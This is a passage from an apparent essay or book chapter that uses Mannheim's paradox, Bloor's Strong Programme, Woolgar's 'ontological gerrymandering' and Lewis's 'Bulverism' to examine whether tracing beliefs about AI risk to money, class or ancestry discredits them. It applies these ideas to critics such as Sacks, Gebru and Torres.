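How much these differences protect a critic therefore depends on what the critic is saying. They protect Sacks very little, because he had the government behind him and charged that donors had caused a belief that people should drop. They protect Gebru considerably when she reports error rates or complains about who controls the field, but hardly at all when she suggests that Bengio came to fear AI out of a wish to feel important. Her suggestion targets his belief, readers can't check his motives, and no standpoint gives her special insight into them.

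## Mannheim's paradox and the case that social origins reach everyone

Critics who say they see AI's harms better from below, or from outside the industry, need to explain why their own place in society doesn't mislead them. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the Hungarian-born sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that social position shapes all political thought, including his own, and then tried to show that political knowledge was still possible. If he was right, "you have origins too" is true of everyone in a political argument, but that leaves open how much follows from it.

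As a young man in Budapest, Mannheim belonged to the circle around Lukács, though he never followed him into communism. He fled to Germany in 1919 and taught there until the Nazis forced him out in 1933. According to Social Theory Applied's *Knowledge and the question of objectivity on Karl Mannheim* (2019), he hoped to counter the habit among politicians of his day of calling their opponents ideologues while exempting themselves. The book was widely discussed in Germany and drew more than thirty major responses before Hitler came to power, including papers by Max Horkheimer, Herbert Marcuse and Hannah Arendt.

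### Unmasking a claim and unmasking a mind

Mannheim thought that people meant two things when they called an opponent's ideas ideological. In the first, which he called the particular conception, a critic doubts certain statements because the truth would hurt the speaker's interests. Suppose a factory owner says that a shorter working day will ruin the town, and a trade unionist answers that he only says so because he would lose money. The owner needn't be lying. Mannheim placed such distortions between deliberate lies and errors that come from a faulty way of thinking, and he thought people often fell into them without noticing. The two can still settle their argument because they agree on what would count as evidence, such as the company's accounts or what happened in a town where the hours are already shorter.

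On the total conception, the critic suspects the owner's whole outlook, including his concepts. Perhaps the owner treats an hour of rest as a loss because his class has learned to see workers as a cost. Opening the accounts won't settle this, because the dispute is now about what they should include. The critic also doesn't have to accuse the owner of any motive, only to assume what the 1936 English edition calls a "correspondence" between a social situation and a point of view. No single person needs to hold the entire outlook. Mannheim thought individual workers shared only fragments of the proletarian way of thinking, and the analyst had to reconstruct the rest.

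The total conception explains more, but it makes argument harder, because someone whose concepts are under suspicion has no agreed way to answer. Evidence can still correct someone who has only made a self-serving claim.

Mannheim then asked whether critics apply their analysis to themselves. Critics who use the special formulation of the total conception treat only their opponents' thought as a product of social position. Those who use the general formulation have what he called the "courage" to treat every point of view this way, including their own. He made this distinction within the total conception, but we can also ask whether people who explain single claims by interests explain their own claims that way.

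### Why the weapon spread

CTWG's *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* summarises the history as Mannheim told it. Napoleon turned "ideologist" into an insult for unworldly doctrinaires. Marxists later built a theory on the same suspicion, arguing that the bourgeoisie as a class had a false understanding of society, not just that individual capitalists were biased. Their opponents then noticed that they could explain socialism the same way.

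Suppose a socialist tells a liberal that belief in free markets expresses the social position of property owners. The socialist also attributes the liberal's standards of evidence to that class outlook, so citing evidence about markets would not help the liberal. The liberal instead replies that socialism expresses the position of industrial workers, or of intellectuals who hope to lead them. The socialist may then claim an exemption because workers, unlike owners, gain from seeing society as it is. But this reason comes from socialist theory, which the liberal has just explained by social position. The liberal has no better reason to claim an exemption. Each can keep claiming one that the other has no grounds to accept, or admit that the analysis applies to both.

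Mannheim thought the general formulation had become "hardly possible to avoid". He can only have meant that consistency required it, because many politicians avoided it easily. In *Ideology as a Cultural System*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz repeated a familiar joke about how they did it: "I have a social philosophy; you have political opinions; he has an ideology."

The American sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1945 that this kind of distrust leads people to stop asking whether an opponent's statement is true and ask instead how anyone could have come to believe it. Mannheim saw this danger too. He defended unmasking as necessary in an age that had to break with many outdated traditions, but conceded that its critics were right about people who did it for its own sake.

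### The paradox

Once Mannheim had adopted the general formulation, he had to apply it to his own book. Geertz called the resulting difficulty "Mannheim's Paradox". Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

1. Social position shapes everything that people think about society.
2. If social position shapes a thought, the thought has no claim to be valid for people in other positions.
3. Premise 1 is itself a thought about society, and the people who hold it have social positions.
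4. So premise 1 has no claim to be valid for people in other positions.

Anyone who uses premise 1 to discredit an opponent therefore seems to lose the right to use it. Geertz compared the puzzle to Zeno's story of Achilles and the tortoise, in which a fast runner apparently can never overtake a slow one. Zeno raised doubts about mathematical reasoning, and Mannheim raised similar doubts about whether sociologists could be objective. Most people who heard Zeno's story still believed that runners can overtake tortoises, so they assumed the reasoning contained a mistake and looked for it. Mannheim thought the mistake in his own paradox was in premise 2.

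### Knowledge from somewhere

If I tell someone that the post office is on the left, my statement depends on which way I am facing, and a listener who doesn't know that may go the wrong way. But the statement isn't an illusion or a matter of taste, and I can still get it wrong. Mannheim thought much of our knowledge of history and politics was similar, in that people can state it only from some position, but what they state can still be true or false. He called this view relationism.

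Mannheim distinguished his position from relativism. In his account, relativists have discovered that historical thinking depends on the thinker's place in life, but they still hold an older ideal of knowledge modelled on "2 x 2 = 4". Nobody can tell from that sum who wrote it, or when. Since no account of the French Revolution meets this standard, relativists conclude that every account is "merely relative". Mannheim instead gave up the standard and held that knowledge from a particular situation is "knowledge none the less". He thought that even a god could not describe history in the form of "2 x 2 = 4", because historical questions and concepts arise only within history.

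In the last year of his life, Mannheim wrote to the sociologist Kurt Wolff that people observe the world from a moving staircase, while philosophers still imagine that they stand on a fixed platform. In *Karl Mannheim and the Sociology of Knowledge*, Kettler and Meja quote this letter as evidence that he never abandoned the idea.

Mannheim thought that tracing a claim to a social position narrows the range over which the claim is likely to hold, and he called this particularization. He rejected the common views that the discovery refutes the claim and that it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. His example was a peasant's son who moves to the city. While he lived in the village, its opinions seemed like plain facts to him. From the city he recognises some of them as "rural", so he has reason to ask whether they hold only for people who live as the villagers do. This doesn't show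 that they are false, even in the city, and he would still have to examine the facts to find out.

This answer suits many cases better than either answer he rejected. An owner's view of the working day may be accurate about costs but inaccurate about how tired the workers get. But Mannheim gave no rule for deciding how far to narrow a claim. In the post office example, the rule is that someone facing the other way replaces "left" with "right". Mannheim hoped to find ways of translating one political outlook into another, but nobody has such a rule for conservatism and socialism. Without one, a hostile reader can narrow an opponent's claim almost to nothing and call the result relationism.

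### The unattached intelligentsia

Mannheim needed people who could combine the partial views, and he thought he had found them in the "socially unattached intelligentsia", a phrase he borrowed from the sociologist Alfred Weber. The German phrase literally means "free-floating", which has encouraged readers to imagine scholars detached from society, with no interests at all.

Mendel shows in *Mannheim's Free-Floating Intelligentsia* that Mannheim had something more modest in mind. In a later essay, Mannheim described intellectuals as standing "between, but not above, the classes". Individual intellectuals could support a party, and often did. As a group, however, they came from many classes and had no single role in production to give them a common interest. Their education had also exposed them to the same conflicts that divided society, so they could consider a problem from several positions,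 while most people knew only one.

Mannheim gave intellectuals the task of forming a synthesis that would be more than a compromise. According to Kettler and Meja, he treated liberalism, conservatism and socialism as the main outlooks of his time, and linked liberalism to the capitalist middle class, conservatism to the classes that had lost power to it, and socialism to industrial workers. He expected each outlook to contain both real knowledge and distortions. Someone who understood all three, and the situation that had produced them, could select what was valid in each. The resulting synthesis would last only as long as that situation did.

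Mannheim knew that intellectuals had blind spots. Books can make readers feel they have shared other people's lives when they have shared none of the hardships, and the leisure to read can hide the strains of ordinary life. His contemporary, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, went further, arguing that traditional intellectuals' belief in their own independence was an ideology and that they generally served the ruling class. On this view, they are unlikely to be impartial arbitrators.

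### If all thought is ideological

Max Horkheimer (1930), in *A New Concept of Ideology?*, objected that Mannheim had made the concept of ideology so general that it no longer had any content. Marxists had used it to attack specific ideas that helped some people dominate others. If everyone's thought is ideological, calling an idea ideological no longer distinguishes it from any other. Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's colleague in the Frankfurt School of critical theorists, complained that Mannheim's approach "calls everything into question and criticizes nothing".

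This is right about the bare label. Everyone has an accent, so we learn something about a stranger only when we hear which accent it is. In the same way, a critic who has adopted the general formulation can still learn a good deal by asking which position shaped a belief and what people in that position tend to overlook. Mannheim stops using the label as an accusation but continues this inquiry. Horkheimer would hardly have thought this a good exchange, because he wanted a concept that helped people fight injustice.

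Horkheimer had a harder objection, about what "social position" means. Marx could say what determined a capitalist's thought because he had a definite theory of classes. Mannheim borrowed that theory when he linked outlooks to classes, but he also treated Marxism as one more partial view. Horkheimer argued that without this theory or another one, the claim that thought depends on a social situation is empty. "Social situation" could refer to property, profession, religion or a general mentality, and a critic could always find one that fitted. Merton similarly complained that Mannheim never clearly explained whether social positions cause beliefs, make them more likely, or merely resemble them.

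I don't think Mannheim has a complete answer. A defender can reply that a sociologist may adopt a theory of society provisionally and revise it, as any scientist would. That is sensible, but it means sociologists have to accept at least one theory of society on the evidence before they can trace anyone's beliefs to their social position.

Horkheimer pressed the same point against Mannheim's test of truth, which judged outlooks partly by whether they suited the reality of their time. Mannheim imagined a landowner whose estate has become a capitalist business, but who still thinks of his labourers as a father thinks of his household. On this test, the landowner's outlook is false because it is out of date. Horkheimer replied that we can say this only if we already know that the estate is a capitalist business, and we know that from many observations of how it works. We can't justify the theory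 behind those observations by saying that it suits the age, because we need the theory to know what the age is like. This objection succeeds, so nobody can dismiss an opponent's outlook as outdated without first establishing the facts that make it so.

Horkheimer also asked of social influence, "why is the insight not just as situationally determined as the error?" If social position shapes true beliefs as well as false ones, then finding that it shaped a belief can't by itself tell us whether the belief is true. Horkheimer meant this as a criticism of Mannheim, but it works at least as well against premise 2, which Mannheim also wanted to reject.

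### Does the theorist get an exemption?

Many critics suspected that Mannheim used the unattached intelligentsia to exempt himself from his own theory. Lukács, his former mentor, charged that he had declared everyone's thought dependent on social position and then made an exception for intellectuals like himself. Merton compared Mannheim to Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Lukács had claimed a similar privilege for the proletariat, but his inconsistency doesn't answer the charge.

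Mannheim's later account of the intelligentsia partly answers the paradox. He distinguished thought that is bound by a social position from thought that is merely connected to one, and he thought intellectuals had escaped only the tighter bond. He attributed their advantage to their varied social backgrounds and their education, both of which are matters of degree that sociologists can study. He could therefore claim, without contradicting himself, that some people have a wider view than others, and explain why. But Mannheim was an intellectual himself, and an intellectual might be expected to believe that intellectuals have the wider view.

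The philosopher Karl Popper thought Mannheim was looking for objectivity in the wrong place. Reynolds (2021), in *The Sociologist of Knowledge in the Positivism Dispute*, recounts a story Popper told in a 1961 debate with Adorno. An anthropologist sat silently through a day of discussion at a conference, then explained that he had ignored what people were saying in order to study how they behaved as a group. He could explain anybody's argument this way, including an objection to his own method, so nobody could argue with him. In an earlier book, Popper had called such reasoning "socioanalysis" and compared it to psychoanalysis, because both let people explain away criticism instead of answering it. The Spectator (1956) carried the same complaint, that people who are busy looking for each other's social biases can't have a reasonable discussion.

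This is a powerful objection to the special formulation. Someone who explains away every opponent but no ally is immune to correction. The general formulation removes that immunity, because the anthropologist would have to treat his own remark as group behaviour too, with no more authority than anyone else's. But it doesn't restart the discussion, because people have to return to the evidence for that. Mannheim accepted this in principle, but his procedure gives them little help in doing it.

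Popper proposed that objectivity "rests solely upon pertinent mutual criticism". A scientist can be as biased as anyone, as long as rivals are free to test the results. He thought this process tended to eliminate the effects of a researcher's social background in the long run. His view has a clear advantage over Mannheim's because nobody has to find an unbiased person or class. But if all the critics share a bias, they may never criticise it, as Harding's argument about repeated experiments shows. Collecting people from many positions, which interested Mannheim, is a remedy for that weakness. The two views are more compatible than Popper allowed, since mutual criticism works best among people whose biases differ.

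Other sociologists tried to escape the paradox by exempting social science from it. As Geertz reports, Werner Stark compared thought that follows social facts to a clear stream, and ideological thought to a muddy river. Talcott Parsons proposed checking ideologies against the findings of social science, which would show that some selected true statements in an unbalanced way and others contained false ones. Parsons's distinction is useful wherever such findings exist and both sides accept them. Geertz objected that these writers had defined ideology as a defect, and so could hardly expect the people they studied to regard them as neutral. He thought Mannheim had ended up in a relativism that made Mannheim himself uncomfortable.

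### What his defenders keep

More recent scholars have defended Mannheim mostly by attributing weaker claims to him. Kettler and Meja do not reargue the philosophical case, and they praise his honesty about difficulties that he never resolved. On their reading, he thought that studying the origins of ideas led people to consider outlooks they would otherwise have ignored, and so prepared them to judge better, but he did not think that an idea's origin could determine whether it was valid. The political theorist Peter Breiner likewise reads him as a student of political conflict, who wanted to help people who had to act among competing ideologies by mapping how those ideologies depend on one another.

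Reynolds notices that Mannheim's critics disagree about what he did wrong. Popper treated him as an enemy of the open society who had grand plans for remaking it, while Adorno treated him as a defender of the existing order. Reynolds thinks both missed Mannheim's main interest, which was how people could learn to criticise their own position as well as society.

These readings make the paradox much less threatening. If Mannheim offered a discipline for thinkers rather than a proof that his own view escaped social influence, he could admit that his position limited him and still defend his theory. But the theory then gives nobody a way to win an argument. A sociologist who has practised the discipline can tell an opponent what each of their positions may have led them to miss, but they still have to find out who is right.

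### The same test for the AI camps

David Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" uses the particular conception of ideology, since he explained only his opponents' belief by the money behind it. Because the suspicion concerns particular claims, both sides still share standards of evidence and can examine grants, filings and polls. If Sacks applied the same suspicion to himself, he would have to count venture capital among the interests that shape opinions about AI. He could still argue that donors have exaggerated the danger, but he could no longer ask people to drop the belief because someone with a stake had promoted it, since the same reasoning would apply to his own belief.

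Tyler Johnston's study of the backlash comes closer to the general version, because he extends his suspicion to the safety camp. But his subject was the other side's money, and he did not examine his allies at the same length.

Gebru and Torres come closer to the total conception, because they criticise a whole outlook and the community that holds it. But they mostly use the special formulation. To adopt the general one, they would have to examine their own position with equal care. People who study discrimination, and who have watched companies ignore it, may be quick to notice whom a vision of the future leaves out, but slow to take seriously a danger that their rivals made famous. They would also have to analyse Gebru's complaint that her opponents had drawn away the field's money and attention. The critique would still describe what longtermists tend to overlook, but it would no longer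 give readers a reason to ignore what longtermists say about AI.

In a footnote mentioned in CTWG's summary, Mannheim warned against tracing ideas back as far as possible, because the search has no natural end. He wanted to know which groups held an idea now and what situation sustained it. By that standard, tracing a present-day laboratory's ideas back to Galton matters less than knowing who works there, and tracing Gebru's ideas back to royalist Anglicans hardly matters.

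Silva and Oduro came closer to the general formulation than most, since they criticised AI ethics as well as AI safety, but they did not apply the same scrutiny to Wynter's theory, which they worked from. Members of the safety camp use the special formulation too whenever they attribute a skeptic's doubts to profit or professional pride but treat their own alarm as a plain response to the evidence.

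The general formulation casts more doubt on some claims about AI than on others. Mannheim applied it to thought about history, politics and society, and excluded sums like 2 x 2 = 4. The claim that advanced AI could kill everyone mixes different kinds of thought. Part of it concerns what a machine can do, such as whether a model will deceive the people testing it, and engineers from any camp can run that test. Another part concerns how companies and governments would behave if they had such a machine, and here a libertarian investor and a trade unionist are likely to start from different assumptions. A third part concerns how to rank extinction against harms that are already happening. If Mannheim was right, social position should affect the last two parts much more than the first. A critic who has traced a forecaster's social position therefore knows which parts of the forecast to examine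 closely, but can't use that position to dismiss the test results.

### Who could combine the views?

It is hard to name a group in the AI dispute that could fill the role Mannheim gave the intelligentsia, whose members were supposed to bring in experience from every class. The Abdallas found that many computer scientists at universities, the obvious candidates, have taken money from technology companies. People who can follow the technical arguments about AI also tend to share an education and often an employer. Reporters' backgrounds are somewhat more varied, though a donor to AI safety pays for some of their jobs.

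Individual converts are more promising. Like the peasant's son in the city, Torres and Bengio have each held two different outlooks. But leaving one camp usually means joining another. The peasant's son may understand the village better than his new neighbours do, but he may also exaggerate its narrowness to show that he belongs in the city.

Bristow and colleagues probably come nearest to what Mannheim wanted, because they describe the ethics and safety camps in terms that members of both could accept. But where the camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, no mediator can reach a credible estimate by combining "negligible" and "serious". The average of two bad estimates is usually also bad, so somebody has to investigate the likelihood itself.

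A mixed group of people with known attachments could do some of this better than an unattached class. A safety researcher, an auditor of discrimination, an investor and a skeptic could agree beforehand on what each expects an AI system to do in a test, and then run the test together. Each would have a motive to catch the others' mistakes, as Popper wanted, and their differences would make it less likely that they all missed the same thing. They would make less progress on what counts as a catastrophe, because no test they could agree on would settle how to weigh a small chance of extinction against an injustice that is certain.

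## The case that explaining a belief socially does not discredit it

Mannheim left mathematics and most of natural science out of his theory that social position shapes thought. In 1976 the sociologist David Bloor removed this exemption, proposing that sociologists explain the content of physics the same way they explain religious or political belief. He denied that such an explanation gives anyone a reason to stop believing physics. If he was right, the camps in the AI dispute do not refute each other's beliefs by tracing them to money, class or ancestry.

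### The Strong Programme

Bloor worked at the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, which taught science students about science's place in society. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), he recalled that he and his colleagues Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin all had scientific backgrounds and thought in similar ways. They wanted to study science as scientists study anything else, by looking for causes.

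Bloor thought that sociologists had been too timid. They investigated all sorts of other beliefs but stopped short of what scientists believed about nature. As Timur explains in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, Bloor used "knowledge" for whatever people confidently believe and live by, whether or not it is true. He gave his "Strong Programme" for studying it four tenets:

1. Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring a belief about, some of which are social and some not.
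2. Impartiality: they explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones.
3. Symmetry: they use the same types of cause to explain both.
4. Reflexivity: their explanations must in principle apply to sociology too.

Symmetry caused the most trouble. The philosopher Imre Lakatos had explained scientists' sound beliefs by logic and evidence, and left only their errors to sociologists. Nineteenth-century doctors, for example, disagreed about whether cholera spread through water or foul air. A historian using Lakatos's approach would say that the doctors who blamed water had followed the evidence, and would look for pride or politics behind the belief in foul air. Bloor would have the historian ask where the doctors on both sides had trained, whom they trusted and which cases they had seen. The doctors who blamed the air had some evidence too, since cholera was often worse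 in districts that stank.

None of this makes the two theories of cholera equally good. Bloor told Briatte that his critics had misread his call for equal curiosity as a claim of equal validity. He rejected the idea that "anything goes", and he called it "completely indefensible" to read the programme as a claim that evidence doesn't influence scientists. Freedman (2005) likewise treats the programme as purely descriptive, meant to explain why people hold their beliefs, which is a separate task from judging those beliefs.

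### Does having a cause make a belief false?

Critics argued that the reflexivity tenet made the programme self-refuting. If social causes produce everybody's beliefs, they said, then social causes also produced Bloor's belief in the Strong Programme, and nobody else has a reason to accept it.

Bloor answered that the objection assumes a belief with a social cause must be false or unjustified. He traced this assumption to Francis Bacon's view that our faculties find the truth unless something interferes with them. He countered with research in which people who were somewhat anxious or hungry learned better than people in a neutral state, so an outside influence can improve someone's chances of getting things right. Without the assumption, the programme easily passes its own test. A sociologist can explain Bloor's views by his scientific training and his colleagues in Edinburgh, but must still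 find out whether those views are correct.

Timur suspects that Bloor chose an easy opponent, since hardly any philosopher thinks the truth of "water is H2O" depends on what led chemists to believe it. Robert Nola raised a harder objection, aimed at relativism. Mary Hesse had defended the programme by saying that its claims are true relative to a culture that accepts it. Nola replied that Hesse means her statement about what is true relative to that culture to be true without qualification. Timur sides with Nola here but thinks the reflexivity tenet survives, because it is only the claim that belief in the programme has causes. He compares it to determinism. A determinist has to admit that her belief in determinism had a cause, but that doesn't make determinism true only for her.

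Bloor's answer works when the question is whether a belief is true, but people who debunk a belief usually attack its justification. A clockmaker uses springs and gears to explain the time shown by both a working clock and a stopped one. Someone who learns that a clock's spring has broken should still stop relying on it, even if it happens to be right. Bloor's argument shows that a belief isn't defective just because a mechanism produced it. The particular mechanism may still be defective, as it was with Nysha's butterfly book, whose author had no contact with Namibia.

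Some social causes of a belief are even reasons to trust it. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* proposes that sociologists study how scientific institutions work to explain why science is more rational than non-science. If a laboratory's rivals have the motive and means to check its results, that social fact should make outsiders more confident in what the laboratory reports.

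In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism*, the sociologist Steve Woolgar (2022) recalls an Oxford seminar where the philosopher Bill Newton-Smith asked how much he would have to pay Bloor to make him believe that a fact was true. The question is funny because it is much easier to pay people to assert something than to believe it. But a salary can keep someone for ten years among the colleagues and problems that lead to a belief. The money then helps cause the belief without being anyone's reason for holding it, and this is probably the more common situation among AI researchers on a donor's grant or a company's payroll.

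### Ontological gerrymandering

In the same period, other sociologists were studying how conditions such as crime and drug use come to count as social problems. In a 1985 paper, Woolgar and Dorothy Pawluch found that these sociologists explained some claims by the interests and circumstances of the people who made them but treated other claims as plain fact, drawing the boundary wherever it suited their argument. Woolgar and Pawluch called this "ontological gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party.

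One of their examples was marijuana. The standard explanation went like this:

1. Attitudes to smoking marijuana changed over a period of years.
2. Marijuana itself did not change.
3. So the change in attitudes must have come from social forces and interests.

The argument depends on step 2, the analyst's statement that the drug stayed the same. He treats what police, doctors and campaigners said about the drug as claims to be explained, but expects readers to accept his own statement as fact. People can dispute it, and Woolgar mentions claims that new growing methods have made marijuana stronger since the 1970s. Even if the drug had stayed the same, people might have learned more about it, and then evidence would account for some of the change in what they said.

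Woolgar had made a similar complaint about the Strong Programme in 1981. Its followers treated scientific knowledge as socially constructed but took for granted the interests they used to explain it. A person's interests are hard to identify. Critics who agree about which donors had ties to Anthropic have still inferred both that the donors want people alarmed about AI and that they want the remedies kept mild.

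### The same pattern in writing about AI

David Sacks's use of an opinion poll closely resembles the marijuana argument. Americans in the poll were gloomier about AI than Chinese respondents, and he took this as evidence that effective-altruist money had soured American opinion. That inference holds only if AI is much the same in both countries, with the same benefits for people to notice. But Chinese and American workers have different jobs to lose, and they use different products under different laws.

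Sacks also explained Americans' pessimism about AI but not Chinese optimism. Bloor's symmetry tenet would require him to ask what produced the optimism too, in a country where the state promotes AI and controls the press. By leaving that out, he treated AI's benefits as something anyone would see if nobody interfered, much as Bacon thought of truth.

AlgorithmWatch's position paper takes present harms as given and attributes the attention to future catastrophes to longtermist ideology. Yet the concern with present harms has a history too. Somebody had to decide what would count as discrimination by a computer program, choose what to measure and persuade a foundation to pay for it. AlgorithmWatch could answer that it has documented present harms, while nobody has documented an extinction. That is a good answer, but it rests on evidence. If it succeeds, it gives readers a reason to put present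 harms first that doesn't depend on the history of longtermism.

The usual remedy, as Puddephatt (2021) describes it in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker*, is to treat every party's claims as putative, meaning that they may or may not be true. A historian of the AI dispute could then treat the claim that a hiring program rejects qualified women the same way as the claim that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. But an employer deciding whether to withdraw the program would also need to know its error rates.

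### How far to turn the method on itself

If analysts keep drawing these boundaries, one response is to point them out everywhere, including in one's own work. Woolgar and Malcolm Ashmore argued for this in the opening chapter of Woolgar's collection *Knowledge and Reflexivity* (1988). *Reflexivity and "Mannheim's Paradox"* (Xiao 2004) summarises their history of the field. Early scholars took both science and their own methods at face value. Constructionists then questioned science but still trusted their own methods, and Woolgar and Ashmore wanted to question both. Several chapters in the collection include a "Reflexion" on the people who wrote them.

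Michael Mulkay's chapter shows how this could weaken an author's own conclusions. He argued that scientists rely on interpretation when they judge one experiment to be a repetition of another. But he had reached his own conclusions by interpreting sameness and difference in texts, so he admitted that readers had no very strong reason to accept them. He could at least say that his chapter was an example of what it described.

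Even the Strong Programme's supporters hesitated to apply reflexivity to their own work. According to Xiao, Woolgar complained that they advised sociologists to set reflexivity aside when explaining things in practice, and Bloor was among those who objected when Ashmore tried to study the programme's own research reflexively.

In *Epistemological Chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) compared a contest among sociologists to the game in which young people run across a road in front of traffic, and the last to cross is the bravest. Each new school doubted something its predecessors had taken for granted and then called them timid. Collins and Yearley thought the contest had gone wrong and declined to take part. In their view, a sociologist studying arguments about nature should treat the social world as real, just as a physicist at the bench treats nature as real. People can learn to move between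 these standpoints without defending all of them at once.

Ashmore and Mulkay strongly opposed this exemption for sociology, and Xiao likens the exemption to covering one's own ears while stealing a bell. But Collins (2008), in *Actors' and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, makes a reasonable practical case for it. He argues that justification has to stop somewhere, and that researchers shouldn't abandon a working method just because they find a philosophical difficulty in it. He and Yearley had earlier warned that too much reflection on method ends in paralysis.

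The French sociologist Bruno Latour rejected Woolgar's remedy for a different reason. He argued that an author who comments on his own text, and then on that commentary, produces more text of the same kind, and that the last layer is no more reflexive than the others. By 2022 Woolgar himself regarded ontological gerrymandering as unavoidable, because sociologists always apply their doubt selectively. He said the point had never been simply to scold people for error.

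If Woolgar is right about that, showing that Sacks or AlgorithmWatch does it proves little. Collins offers a more useful test. When he studied scientific controversies, he too would at some point stop accepting the scientists' account and substitute his own. He defended this partly by saying that he always did it at roughly the same point, whichever side had won, so he couldn't be choosing the point to favour one side.

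Collins thought that colleagues who had moved into policy were less consistent. When officials or companies declared that scientists had settled the safety of genetically modified crops, analysts replied that the controversy was still open. But they called the controversy over lung cancer closed when tobacco companies said that scientists still disagreed, and they said the dissenters were serving the industry. Collins suspected that some of them chose whichever answer suited their politics, though this was only his impression and he had not counted cases.

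He did not propose keeping every question open. Physicists regularly get letters from strangers who think they have refuted relativity, and a patient sociologist could show that nobody had conclusively disproved any given letter, but governments can't suspend physics funding until somebody does. In practice, people have to treat some disputes as over, and it is difficult to do so on grounds they would also accept when the answer is unwelcome.

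Writers on AI can test their own fairness by checking whether they switch from discussing evidence to discussing motives at the same point for every camp. Someone who answers a study of biased software with another study, but answers a study of deceptive models with a list of donors, fails this test. So does a safety researcher who answers a skeptic's arguments by attributing them to pride. Experiments can measure how common this selective suspicion is.

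### A tool for anyone

By 2004 Latour had become uneasy about the kind of criticism he had helped to make popular. In his essay "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?", he described reading that a Republican strategist wanted the party to keep stressing the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. Latour had spent years showing how uncertain scientific facts are while scientists are still making them, and the strategist's advice sounded uncomfortably like his own arguments. He noticed the same resemblance in a neighbour who thought him naive for believing that terrorists had carried out the attacks of September 11.

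Latour complained that critics explain away what they don't believe as a projection of other people's wishes, and treat what they do believe as solid fact. They never notice the contradiction because they never apply both treatments to the same thing. Woolgar and Pawluch had described a similar habit, but Latour was more worried about who had picked it up. He wanted critics to stop debunking and show how much a fact depends on the people and instruments that sustain it, so that the public would take better care of it.

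The AI dispute supports part of his worry. Scholars had long used arguments about hidden funding against tobacco and technology companies, and Sacks, a venture capitalist in government, used the same kind of argument against people who wanted AI regulated. But an argument isn't worthless just because anyone can use it. Tobacco companies did pay to spread doubt about the danger of cigarettes. The most damaging evidence was that they knew a good deal about that danger at the time, which a list of their grants could not have shown.

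### What the view costs

If social explanation never discredits a belief, the fear of AI is just as reasonable after Sacks's complaint about donors and Gebru and Torres's history of eugenics. Replies of the same kind would fail too. Tyler Johnston's discovery that industry-linked accounts led the backlash against AI safety would be no reason to doubt what those accounts said. The safety camp might gladly accept this principle for both sides, but it would have to stop answering optimists by pointing out that they own shares in AI companies.

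Bloor's argument shows only that a social cause is not discrediting in itself, so some particular causes may still be discrediting. Suppose someone opposed limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China only because an influencer did. They lose that reason if they learn that the influencer would have recommended whatever the client paid for. Critics who want to discredit a belief through its history must show how the cause kept evidence from influencing the belief, which is usually harder than finding the cause.

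Critics also need an argument that counts against their target in particular. Prescott-Couch (2023), in *Genealogy beyond Debunking*, finds a similar problem in a popular reading of Nietzsche, who traced egalitarian "slave morality" to the resentment that priests and slaves felt towards their masters. On this reading, Nietzsche wanted to show that we can explain moral beliefs without supposing that moral facts exist, and therefore have no reason to believe in such facts. Prescott-Couch objects that this would count equally against the masters' morality, although Nietzsche was mainly attacking slave morality. A critic who relies only on the fact that fear of AI has social causes faces the same problem, because confidence in AI has social causes too.

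Prescott-Couch thinks Nietzsche's real complaint was that slave morality expresses bad character traits and has harmful effects. A history can support such a complaint without debunking anything, by showing how an outlook has benefited the people who adopted it and harmed others. Critics of AI safety could use their histories this way while conceding that the forecasts might be right. They would then need evidence of these effects, and safety researchers could ask for a comparable account of the effects of confidence in AI.

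### What the histories are still good for

Woolgar retells a well-known story about the bicycle. When the Franco-Prussian War ended, manufacturers who had supplied metal tubes for rifles lost their market and turned to making bicycle frames. A cyclist can't learn from this whether a frame will hold, and would do better to test how much weight it takes before it bends. But an engineer might learn that metal owed some of its success to idle factories, and wonder whether anyone had properly tested other materials.

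Histories of AI safety can prompt the same kind of question. Donors who feared losing control of AI helped pay for research on deception and dangerous capabilities. Knowing what they feared helps a reader guess what researchers may have left out. One example is the language filters that Silva and Oduro discuss, which hardly anyone had studied as a safety problem.

The other camps neglect some questions too. Scholars who learned their methods by auditing software in use may have few ways to study a system that hasn't been built. Investors have good reason to pay for estimates of how much AI will add to productivity, but less reason to pay for estimates of who would bear the losses if it went badly wrong. Some of these neglected questions will turn out to have dull answers, because people also neglect questions when they correctly guess that there is little to find.

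## The case that debunking this broad defeats itself

Bloor denied that a social cause discredits a belief. Many people who trace beliefs to money or class assume that it does, and they then have to say whether their own beliefs are discredited too. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, raised this difficulty in a 1941 essay, "Bulverism". He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver grows up convinced that nobody needs to refute an opponent, and that it is enough to assume the opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Meynell (2020), in *Echoes from Eternity 10. Introducing Ezekiel Bulver by C. S. Lewis*, thinks that Bulverism has never been more common than in the age of shaming people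 by tweet.

Lewis was answering followers of Freud and Marx, who said that hidden wishes or class interests taint people's thoughts. He asked whether they meant all thoughts or only some, and whether the taint made a thought unreliable. If it makes all thoughts unreliable, then nobody should rely on Freud's or Marx's theories either. If it doesn't make thoughts unreliable, it is no objection to the views of Freud's and Marx's opponents. And if it makes only some thoughts unreliable, Lewis believed that only ordinary argument could show which. Suppose a man says he has a large bank balance, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend has to check the man's sums, and if they are wrong, it may then be interesting to ask why.

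Lewis reaches much the same conclusion as Mannheim's paradox more directly, but his bank example is less persuasive. If the friend learns that the man got his figure from a forged statement, the friend should stop believing it, even without checking the sums. Like Bloor, Lewis was thinking about whether a claim is true, but debunkers usually attack its justification. Philosophers have since asked whether that attack can succeed without undermining every claim, including the debunkers' own.

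### No neutral place to stand

Amia Srinivasan's *The Archimedean Urge* (2015) criticises people who think they can use sociology, psychology or evolutionary history to discredit philosophers' judgments without making any philosophical judgments of their own. The title refers to Archimedes' reported claim that he could move the Earth if someone gave him a place to stand, which these people think they have found in those fields.

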